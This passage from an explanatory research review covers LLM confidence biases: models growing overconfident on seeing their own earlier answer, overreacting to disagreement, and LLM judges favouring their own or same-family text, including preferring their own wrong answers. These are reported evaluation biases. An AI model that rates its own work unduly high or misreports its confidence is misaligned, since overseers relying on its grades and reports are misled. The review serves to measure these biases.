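A model's own earlier answer is close to this second case, because the same model read the same question both times. Random sampling may have affected which answer it gave, but that randomness carries no information about presidents. The earlier answer can still add information if the model reasoned at length before giving it and the software then discarded the reasoning, since a quick second look might not reproduce the result. Small changes in a prompt also shift a model's estimates, and two slightly different estimates are a little better than one. For a short factual question,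 this justifies at most a small rise in confidence.

A different model with the same accuracy makes partly different mistakes, so its answer gives a judge more new information than the judge's own earlier answer does. An ideal judge would give the other model's answer at least as much weight as its own.

### Why a chosen answer tends to be overrated

Choosing can inflate confidence even in a judge that has no attachment to its choices. Suppose a judge compares two candidate answers, each with a true 50% chance of being right, and misjudges each by 20 points, up or down at random. It rates each candidate at 30% or 70% and picks the higher-rated one. Three times out of four, at least one candidate gets 70%, so the judge overrates its pick by 20 points. The rest of the time both get 30%, and it underrates its pick by 20 points. On average, the pick is overrated by

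$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 20 - \tfrac{1}{4} \times 20 = 10 \text{ points},$$

although the judge's ratings of all candidates are right on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

The remedy is shrinkage, which means moving each rating toward the average, and moving it further when the ratings are less reliable. The ratings in this example are pure noise, so the judge should treat both 30% and 70% as 50%.

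Ratings usually contain some information. Suppose half of all candidates have a true chance of being right of 30% and half have 70%, with the same 20-point errors. Candidates rated 90% then have a true chance of 70%, those rated 10% have 30%, and those rated 50% average 50%. The judge should move each rating halfway toward 50%. After this correction, 70% of the candidates rated at 70% are right. This also holds for the candidates the judge picks, because it picks by rating alone and the correction has removed the expected error in each rating.

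A model that answers a question chooses among candidate answers, and this selection alone can make it overconfident in its choice, whether or not it sees the answer later. Comparing the model's confidence in the same choices with its earlier answer shown and hidden therefore cancels the selection effect.

### The two-turn experiment

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues made this comparison in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), using two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The figures below come from that preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

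In the first turn, the model answered and the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to the letters "a" and "b". They adjusted these probabilities with a setting fitted on 40,000 other questions so that confidence would match accuracy. For Gemma 3 12B, the study's main model, this adjustment shrinks a raw 95% to 71%.

The second prompt repeated the question and varied three things:

- The assistant turn contained either the model's first answer or "xx", with a note from the user that the original answer had been replaced.
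- A second model gave advice that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had also been replaced by "xx".
- The prompt put the second model's accuracy at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%.

The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose its answer and accuracy. Gemma 3 12B answered each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations. The researchers then checked whether the model's final answer differed from its first, and how its confidence in the first answer had changed. The design would not work with people, because they would remember their first answer.

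Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. Seeing the answer raised its confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points, after accounting for the effect of the advice it received. This rise in confidence from seeing one's own earlier choice is called choice-supportive bias.

The bias is clearest when the model receives no advice. When it could see its earlier answer, it never changed that answer, and its confidence rose 21 points, from 75% to 96%. Its confidence stayed almost the same when the answer was hidden. A rise that large would be justified if an independent source that is right 89% of the time had agreed with the answer. But the model saw only its own answer, which added no new evidence, and it was right on about 76% of such questions.

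Other models showed the same bias. Seeing its first answer lowered the rate at which Gemma 3 27B changed its answer by 16.7 points and raised its confidence by 18 points. For GPT-4o, the rate fell by 15.3 points and confidence rose by 14. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, changed its answer in 18.1% of trials with the answer shown and 42.6% with it hidden. The researchers could not measure its confidence because OpenAI did not release its token probabilities. A small DeepSeek model could not follow the advice, and changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

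### Copying, context and the author of the answer

The rise in "confidence" is a rise in the probability that the model writes the same letter again. A language model might repeat a letter just because it appears earlier in the text, so Kumaran and colleagues tested for copying. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time. Its final answer therefore depended on the question as well as the earlier answer.

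This rules out blind copying but not a weaker tendency to repeat an earlier answer. The model could identify the even number, but it still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, averaged over all kinds of advice. The tendency could be stronger on a question about an obscure town, where the model has less knowledge to weigh against the earlier letter.

A second control tested whether models trust whatever is in the prompt more than what they learned in training. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the facts needed to check the earlier answer were there too. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when the answer was shown and 33.2% when it was hidden. The gap was 16 points, compared with 19 in the main experiment, so most of the bias remained. The preprint's main text reports no significant difference in bias between the two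 experiments, but a figure caption reports a significant one.

In the third control, the prompt attributed the earlier answer to another language model "of similar size", and the bias disappeared. Gemma 3 12B changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when the answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. This is better evidence against copying than the even-number test, because a tendency to repeat letters should not depend on who supposedly wrote them.

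An ideal judge would give an equally accurate model's answer at least as much weight as its own. Gemma 3 12B gave it less, which supports Kumaran and colleagues' conclusion that the model stuck to its first answer because it was its own. But the control prompt also described the other model's accuracy as "unknown", while the main experiment did not mention the accuracy of the model's own first answer. A judge that takes "unknown" to mean that a source is as likely to mislead as to help should ignore that source's answer. The control therefore changed both the source of the answer and the information about its accuracy. A version giving the other model's accuracy as 75% would have separated the two effects.

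The result also differs from the code-rating tests, where stating the author in a fresh conversation had little effect. The prompt here instead removed the cue that the conversation would otherwise give about who wrote the answer.

### Stubborn, yet easily talked out of an answer

Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate how far the advice should have moved the models' confidence. If a model is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 56%. If the adviser agrees, it should rise to 88%. Disagreement should therefore move a fairly confident model more than agreement does, so a larger reaction to criticism is not in itself a bias.

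When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far. In the example, a fall 2.58 times as large as the rule prescribes would take confidence from 75% to 27%. The ratios were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o.

With its earlier answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B also switched answers too readily. An ideal judge switches when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy, so an adviser with 60% accuracy should persuade only a judge that is less than 60% confident. Given that adviser, Gemma usually switched unless its initial confidence was above 92%. For an adviser with 70% accuracy, the threshold was 96%. Even when the adviser had 50% accuracy, which the prompt described as random chance, Gemma usually switched if its initial confidence was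 below 77%.

The formula treats the adviser as independent, but the prompt described the adviser as trained on the same dataset. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement should count for less than it does in the formula. The models may therefore have overweighted supporting advice too, though they would still have overweighted it much less than opposing advice.

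These two biases push confidence in opposite directions. The table shows how far each model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, in percentage points:

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | +0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| None | Shown | +21.0 | +14.4 | +13.6 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +5.1 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Agrees | Shown | +9.0 | +6.9 | +4.7 |
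| Disagrees | Hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Disagrees | Shown | +8.6 | +0.7 | −25.0 |

When no adviser disagreed, seeing their earlier answer made all three models overconfident. When an adviser disagreed, the effect depended on whether a model's attachment to its answer was stronger than its overreaction to criticism. Attachment was stronger in Gemma 3 12B. In Gemma 3 27B, the two biases almost cancelled out, so its confidence looked well judged even though both were present. GPT-4o changed a visible answer in 0.7% of trials without advice and in 83.8% when the adviser disagreed, almost as often as when the answer was hidden (87.9%).

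A chatbot can therefore keep a wrong answer that nobody challenges and abandon a right one when someone suggests an alternative. Sycophancy alone doesn't explain this, because a model that simply deferred to others should also give too much weight to agreement, and it should not become more confident merely from seeing its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may contribute to the overreaction to criticism, but they did not test models without that training.

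In the first row, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o lost confidence in their first choice despite getting no advice. Some drop is natural, because if a model chose an option partly due to random error in its favor, its confidence in that option should fall when it evaluates the options again. The models may also have lost confidence because they were told in the prompt that they could change their answer.

The pattern extends beyond questions about latitude. The researchers fitted a statistical model of these influences to Gemma 3 12B's answers on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that they converted to multiple choice with four options. The fitted model then closely predicted Gemma's final confidence and changes of mind on school arithmetic problems, which the researchers had not used for fitting.

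### One's own choice as evidence

In 2017 Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw proposed a "second-order" theory of human confidence that could explain why a person's own choice affects their confidence. They argued that a separate process evaluates the choice using partly different information. That process doesn't have access to all the evidence behind the choice, so it uses the choice itself to infer what the evidence was. In a "first-order" account, by contrast, people read their confidence directly from the evidence that decided their choice.

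It is sensible for a model to give weight to its earlier answer if the process that chose the answer has information that the evaluating process lacks, just as an ideal judge learns from an independent source.

A second-order evaluator can also detect errors. Suppose it gives Monroe a 20% chance of being correct and is then shown that the choosing process picked Monroe. If that process is right 75% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the evaluator's, the evaluator's confidence in the choice should be 43%, which makes the choice more likely wrong than right. A first-order judge choosing between two options can't reach that conclusion, because it always picks the option its evidence favors.

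The theory explains why seeing its earlier answer would raise a language model's confidence, but it does not justify a rise of 21 points. A person may have seen something only briefly or forgotten part of their reasoning, so their earlier choice preserves information they no longer have. A model that rereads a short question has all the information it had the first time.

The result with the other model's answer is harder to reconcile with the theory. If a choice matters because it is a clue to the evidence behind it, another competent model's choice should matter too, and probably more, but Gemma 3 12B ignored it. The theory can explain this if the model treated its own answers as reliable and "unknown" accuracy as no information. Otherwise, something besides inference explains the result, such as a tendency to stay consistent with what the model has already written.

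Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a "drive for self-consistency", and also suggest that a visible answer serves as a proxy for the evidence that produced it. These explanations predict different results when a model sees an answer from another model known to be equally accurate. If the answer serves as a proxy for evidence, the model's confidence should rise at least as much as it does when it sees its own answer, whereas a drive for self-consistency predicts no rise.

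Evidence from matters of taste suggests a larger role for the choice itself. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025), Zhuang, Cao and colleagues had a model choose between two candidates, each described by three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. They then told a second instance of the model (a separate run with its own prompt) which candidate "was chosen" and had it explain what the neutral traits meant. GPT-4o scored each explanation from −5 (unfavorable) to 5 (favorable). In one comparison, explanations of the neutral traits scored 2.3 for the chosen candidate and −1.6 for the rejected one.

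Changing "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" widened the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected candidates from 3.9 points to 5.8, so two-thirds of the larger gap was present even when the prompt did not say who had chosen. The additional effect of "by you" is uncertain, because the 2.3 score rose by only 1.2 points and its reported standard error is 2.09. Zhuang and colleagues tested whether chosen and rejected candidates scored differently under each wording, but did not report testing whether the wording changed the gap.

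The researchers also gave 284 people a similar task, and their scores averaged 2.11 for the candidate they chose and −2.17 for the one they rejected. People also tend to remember their past choices too favorably. Scores on this kind of task are weaker evidence about confidence in facts than the latitude questions are, because a neutral trait has no correct interpretation and a model may take "was chosen" as a request to explain the decision.

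### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The two-turn experiment measured confidence from token probabilities rather than using the confidence the models stated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found only a moderate correlation between the two measures, about 0.3 to 0.4 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models tested it helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

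*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigated where a model's stated confidence comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that it can use when processing later tokens. The researchers changed the activations at particular positions and measured the effect on the model's stated confidence.

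The most important position was the line break straight after the answer, before the model writes its rating. Replacing the activations there with those from a question on which the model had low confidence lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer had not changed. Preventing the position where the model writes its rating from drawing directly on the question and answer had no more effect than a control. In a test with a shorter prompt, preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of ratings, roughly twice as many as in the control. The model therefore seems to evaluate an answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve the result later.

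Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained up to 38%. Changing activations just before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first token, had no effect on stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, which is consistent with a second-order account.

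Stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well (AUROC 0.71) than the answer's average token probability did (0.75), so a separate evaluation is not necessarily more accurate. The researchers also put the answer in the prompt, which they point out produces the same activations as having the model write it. If so, the evaluation depends on reading the answer in its context, and an answer the model did not choose should trigger the same process. This fits the large gaps that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found with such answers.

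What this evaluation measures may not be correctness alone. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. In a later prompt, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, he compared how well it predicted that decision with how well it predicted correctness:

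$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The gap averaged 0.16 for stated confidence and was close to zero for token probabilities. A stated confidence of 90% was therefore a better sign that the model would stand by its answer than that the answer was right. The gap was about as large in models that reason before answering, but in those models token probabilities were no longer clearly better than stated confidence at predicting correctness, and stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

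Part of this gap could arise mechanically. If a model withholds every answer that it rates below 70%, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly they predict correctness. For the four models that did not reason first, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). He interprets it as a separate signal of readiness to commit to an answer. But an error in the rating that carried over to the later decision would give the same result, so the analysis shows that the rating and the decision share some influence unrelated to correctness but does not identify it.

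Choice-supportive bias could explain some of the gap. The models saw their own answer both when they stated their confidence and when they decided whether to stand by it, but the token probabilities came from when they first answered. If seeing the answer raised confidence by different amounts on different questions, it would shift the rating and the decision together without changing the token probabilities. The experiment had no condition with the answer hidden or attributed to another model, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from this bias.

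In Gemma 4 31B, most of the signal for readiness to commit appeared after the model had answered. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations predicted the later decision about withholding the answer with an AUROC of 0.68 at the end of the question and 0.94 just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt about withholding it. Just after the answer, the AUROC for predicting correctness was only 0.66. Kumaran suggests that a model may build this signal from cues such as how easily it produced the answer, but he did not test which cues it uses.

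## How models rate their own text against text by others

Developers often have language models grade text because human graders are slow and expensive. In the usual design, several models answer the same questions, and a judge model scores the answers, ranks them or picks the better of two. If the judge also wrote some of the answers, researchers can look for self-preference, a tendency to rate its own text above text by others whether or not the higher rating is deserved. The answers normally appear in a fresh prompt without the models' names, so the judge can rely only on the text.

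The labeling experiments held the answer fixed. When a model compares its own text with text by others, the texts differ and may also differ in quality, so a strong model may favor its own answers because they are better.

### A preference that correctness explains

Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions. Both are right on 50, only A is right on 40, and only B is right on 10. Model A then judges the 50 questions on which exactly one of them is right, and picks the right answer every time. It has chosen its own answer 40 times out of 50, which looks like an 80% preference for itself. Sorting the questions by who was right removes the apparent bias:

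| Who was right | Questions | Times A chose its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 40 | 40 |
| Only B | 10 | 0 |

A biased judge with the same record might also pick its own answer on eight of the ten questions it got wrong, which would raise its raw preference to 96%. But a model whose answers were better in 96% of its comparisons would get the same figure without any bias.

### Questions with known answers

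*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 questions from MMLU, and programming tasks that can be checked by running the code (MBPP+). Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models, ranging in size from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, and could declare a tie. Judges saw each pair in both orders, because they often favor an answer for its position in the pair. Contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

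Harmful self-preference means preferring one's own wrong answer to another model's right one. For a given opponent, its rate is

$$\frac{\text{cases where the judge is wrong, the opponent is right, and the judge prefers its own answer}}{\text{cases where the judge is wrong and the opponent is right}},$$

and the researchers averaged this over the seven opponents. They also measured how often a preference was justified. For this they took the questions on which only one of the two models was right, and counted how many of the judge's choices of its own answer were correct.

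The largest judge, Qwen2.5 72B, scored high on both:

| Task | Preferred its own answer, all questions | Justified share of such preferences | Harmful self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 55% | 97% | 86% |
| MMLU | 52% | 84% | 73% |
| MBPP+ | 31% | 85% | 63% |

The last two columns are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong when its opponent is right. Suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 disputed questions and its opponent is right on the other five. If the model picks its own answer on all 95 and on four of the five, then 96% of its preferences for its own answers are justified (95 of 99), but its harmful rate is 80% (four of five).

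More accurate models were better judges, but they also preferred their own answers more often and, on mathematics and MMLU, had higher rates of harmful self-preference. On disputed mathematics questions, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer almost regardless of whether it was right. It did so 86% of the time when it was wrong, as the table shows, and at least 92% of the time when it was right. The second figure follows from its accuracy as a judge, which was 92% across all disputed mathematics questions and far lower on those it had got wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues compare the 86% with the 55% for all questions, which suggests that the bias is concentrated on wrong answers. That comparison is misleading because the 55% includes questions that both models got right, where a tie is the natural verdict.

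How often a model preferred its own wrong answer depended heavily on which model wrote the right one. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own wrong answer to GPT-4o's right answer in 21% of cases, but it preferred its own in every case when the right answer came from Llama 3.2 1B. Both comparisons involved its own wrong answers, so a preference for its own text can't explain the difference. A very small model may give poor reasoning even when its answer is correct, and the questions it gets right but a much larger model gets wrong may be unusual.

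### Stronger judges as the reference

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) substitutes the combined verdict of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which it calls the gold judgment. Its DBG score is the difference between the scores a judge model gives its own answers and the gold judgments of those answers.

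They derived the score from a standard model of paired comparisons. Let δ be the true quality gap between the judge's answer and its opponent's, and let *b* be the judge's bias toward its own answer. With σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability,

$$P(\text{judge prefers its own answer}) = \sigma(\delta + b), \qquad \text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\bigr].$$

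The DBG score is the share of comparisons a model wins when it is the judge, minus the share it wins under the gold judgment. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, but they won 54.5% of the time under the gold judgment, so its DBG score was about −2 points. Comparing Qwen's verdicts only with Llama's, which split the wins evenly, would have suggested mild self-preference by Qwen.

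The score depends on the opponent as well as on the bias. A bias of *b* = 0.5 raises an evenly matched model's win rate from 50% to 62%, but if the model would win 95% of the time without bias, its win rate rises only to about 97%. Scores for different pairings are therefore not directly comparable.

The researchers sampled 500 items from each of three datasets: AlpacaEval (general requests), a German–English translation set and TruthfulQA. On 100 AlpacaEval items, human annotators agreed with the gold judgment 74% of the time, but the overall win rates were close, at 63% from the annotators and 66% from the models.

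Larger models appeared less biased, but random guessing by smaller models could explain the difference. When the opponent was Llama 3.1 70B, the DBG score was 41.7% for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1% for Qwen2.5 14B. A judge that guesses at random picks its own answer half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of comparisons, its DBG score will be 42% (50 minus 8) even if it has no preference for its own text.

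### The same mistake from another model

A judge can also prefer its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering. Suppose a model is asked to name the third US president and answers "James Monroe". Later, as a judge, it prefers that answer to another model's correct answer, "Thomas Jefferson". It may favor its own text, or it may still be wrong about who the third president was. If the error is the reason, it should prefer "James Monroe" just as strongly when another model wrote it.

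Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built this comparison into repetitions of four earlier studies, including the two above. For each question on which the judge's own answer was the worse one, they substituted another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent:

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{judge picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's worse answer}).$$

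Across 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons, an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared for other models' answers. The remaining 10.4% was statistically significant in about half of the tests. The 89.6% figure is an average of percentage reductions, and a test in which the preference reversed counts as a reduction of more than 100%, so the average obscures large differences between models.

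For AlpacaEval, Roytburg and colleagues used the answers and gold judgments that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released. The results for Qwen2.5 show how guessing can pass for bias:

| Qwen2.5 judge | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
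| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge picked the worse answer about half the time, whether that answer was its own or another model's. Larger judges picked their own worse answers less often, but more of those mistakes depended on the answer being theirs. This largely resolves the disagreement over the effect of size.

The excess also varied by task. On MATH500, it was significant for only two of eleven judges, Qwen2.5 32B and 72B, but on MMLU for seven, including all five Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong MMLU answers a 62% chance of being better than the right one, and other models' wrong answers about 43%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 65% and 42%. These two comparisons are based on only 50 and 58 questions, but for both models roughly a third of the apparent bias remained after the control, far more than the overall average.

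Two wrong answers may not be equally convincing to a judge. On a four-option question, the judge's own wrong answer is the one it found most plausible, and another model may have chosen a different wrong option. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise. When the answers match, the remaining preference could come from the explanations, which each model writes in its own way.

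When comparing news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed a bias against their own text. They were 18 to 23 points less likely to pick the worse summary when it was their own than when another model had written it. GPT-5 determined which summaries were worse, so the result depends on its judgments.

### Adjusting for quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, replaced the reference judges with people and compared scores by regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate effect of each factor. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3 models, answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators rated every answer on qualities such as completeness, helpfulness and factual correctness, and the nine models rated the answers too. The researchers then fitted

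$$\text{judge's score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon.$$

*S* is the average human rating. For judge *j*, δⱼ measures how lenient the judge is, and βⱼ measures how closely its scores follow the human ratings. The self-preference term γⱼ applies only to the judge's own answers, and λ applies only to answers by other models from the same developer. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for each rated quality, and error. For example, if βⱼ = 0.8 and γⱼ = 0.25, a judge that gives 0.40 to another model's answer with a human rating of 0.5 will give 0.65 to an answer of its own with the same human rating.

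The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no effect, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, which is small but as large as the gap between some leading models. The estimates barely changed when the researchers controlled for length or replaced the human ratings with those of other models.

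Noise in the human ratings could produce part of this pattern. When a measure of quality is noisy, regression underestimates the effect of quality and counts some of a strong model's real advantage as self-preference. If noise halved the estimate of a βⱼ that was really 1, a true advantage of 0.04 would appear as a bias of 0.02. Noise would also make weak models look too harsh on themselves, as Llama 3 8B did. Agreement among the three annotators was modest by the usual statistic, 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. However, noise does not explain well why Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave high scores to the much older Claude 2.

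*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares only answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval requests, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders, and the researchers measured how often it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted from this the rate at which the model chose a designated answer both times when both answers came from other models.

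Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers and nine favored those of others. The two extremes were:

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

So self-preference is not universal, at least on everyday requests. But the quality matching is rough, because the two scoring models' ratings of the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the allowed gap. The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. Either answer in an outside pair can be the designated one, so on average, the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for inconsistent verdicts but not for the judge's taste, so a model that prefers long answers and also writes them will still appear to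 favor itself.

### Grading one criterion at a time

A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, such as "the reply contains no commas", and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. The judge doesn't compare texts or pick a number, so this method might leave little room for self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using twelve models that each answered and judged.

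They counted how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it, and divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for other developers' models:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Two of the benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions about form, and the researchers used 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests as the criteria. The third, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and criteria written by people. It has no answer key for whether a reply meets them, so a majority vote of five judges from different families served as the reference. The ratios for the largest models were:

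| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Judges still showed self-preference when the criteria were objective, but most effects were small. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant. The effect on IFEval was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they graded criteria one by one.

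GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is hard to interpret. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so it rarely passed other models' failures, and dividing by a very small rate gives a large ratio. A judge that passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20. GPT-5 may also misread a problem when it writes a program, and misread it the same way when it checks the tests. Pombal and colleagues controlled for programs that are hard for everyone by grouping programs according to how accurately all twelve judges graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 for the two hardest groups and 7 for the next, but zero for the easiest. This grouping does not control for weaknesses particular to GPT-5. Comparing GPT-5's verdicts on its own failures with its verdicts on other models' failures of the same tests would control for them better.

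On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than the reference, after adjustment for its general strictness. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points more. Both Llama 4 judges had ratios clearly below 1.

### Models of the same family

If a judge model favors text by a closely related model, the reason cannot be that it wrote the text itself. A model's preference for text from its own family is therefore a useful comparison for its preference for its own text, but differences in answer quality can distort both.

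In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had one judge from each of four model families compare answers to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own text. The researchers collected 9,312 verdicts and measured each judge's support for each family as the share of comparisons that the family won, counting a tie as half a win.

The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% and the other families an average of 46.0%, an apparent bias of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%, so it seemed fair. But every judge tended to rate Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. Awuni and colleagues instead held the family being judged fixed and changed the judge:

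| Family being judged | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favor their own model families equally. Controlling for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons did not reduce the effect, although the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labeled.

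The same check weakens the evidence for one of the family effects that Pombal and colleagues reported. On HealthBench, the two larger Gemma judges overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3.1 and 4.4 points. But two Qwen judges overrated it by 4.1 and 4.9 points, so the overrating was not particular to Gemma judges. GPT-5's high score for itself is more unusual, because nine of the other eleven judges scored GPT-5 below the reference.

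Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied the fixed-answer comparison to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models, two from each of four families, answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For every answer, the researchers took

$$\text{rank bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the judge that wrote it}.$$

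All eight judges had a positive bias, which averaged 1.22 places and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 had a raw win rate of 99.4% when it ranked its own answers against its competitors', but the other judges also ranked it first overall, and its rank bias was only 0.97 places. The judges favored their own answers even when the answers' authors were not named. On a subset of 200 questions, the average bias was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them.

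The two judges from the same family as the author together ranked an answer 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say that their analysis cannot separate a preference for the judge's own answers from one for its family's, because the author is one of the two judges. The two averages do allow a rough separation, however. Let *a* be the number of places by which the author ranks its answer above the ranking from other families, and *s* the same number for the other model in the author's family. The 1.22 compares the author with seven judges, one of which is that other model, so

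$$a - \frac{s}{7} = 1.22, \qquad \frac{a+s}{2} = 1.27,$$

which gives *a* ≈ 1.39 and *s* ≈ 1.16. A related model that had not written the answer was therefore about five-sixths as favorable to it as the author was. Most of the effect seems to come from something that related models share, such as style, knowledge or ideas of what makes a good answer. Whether that shared taste is a mistake is unclear, since the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete.

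### Preference between texts and confidence in a claim

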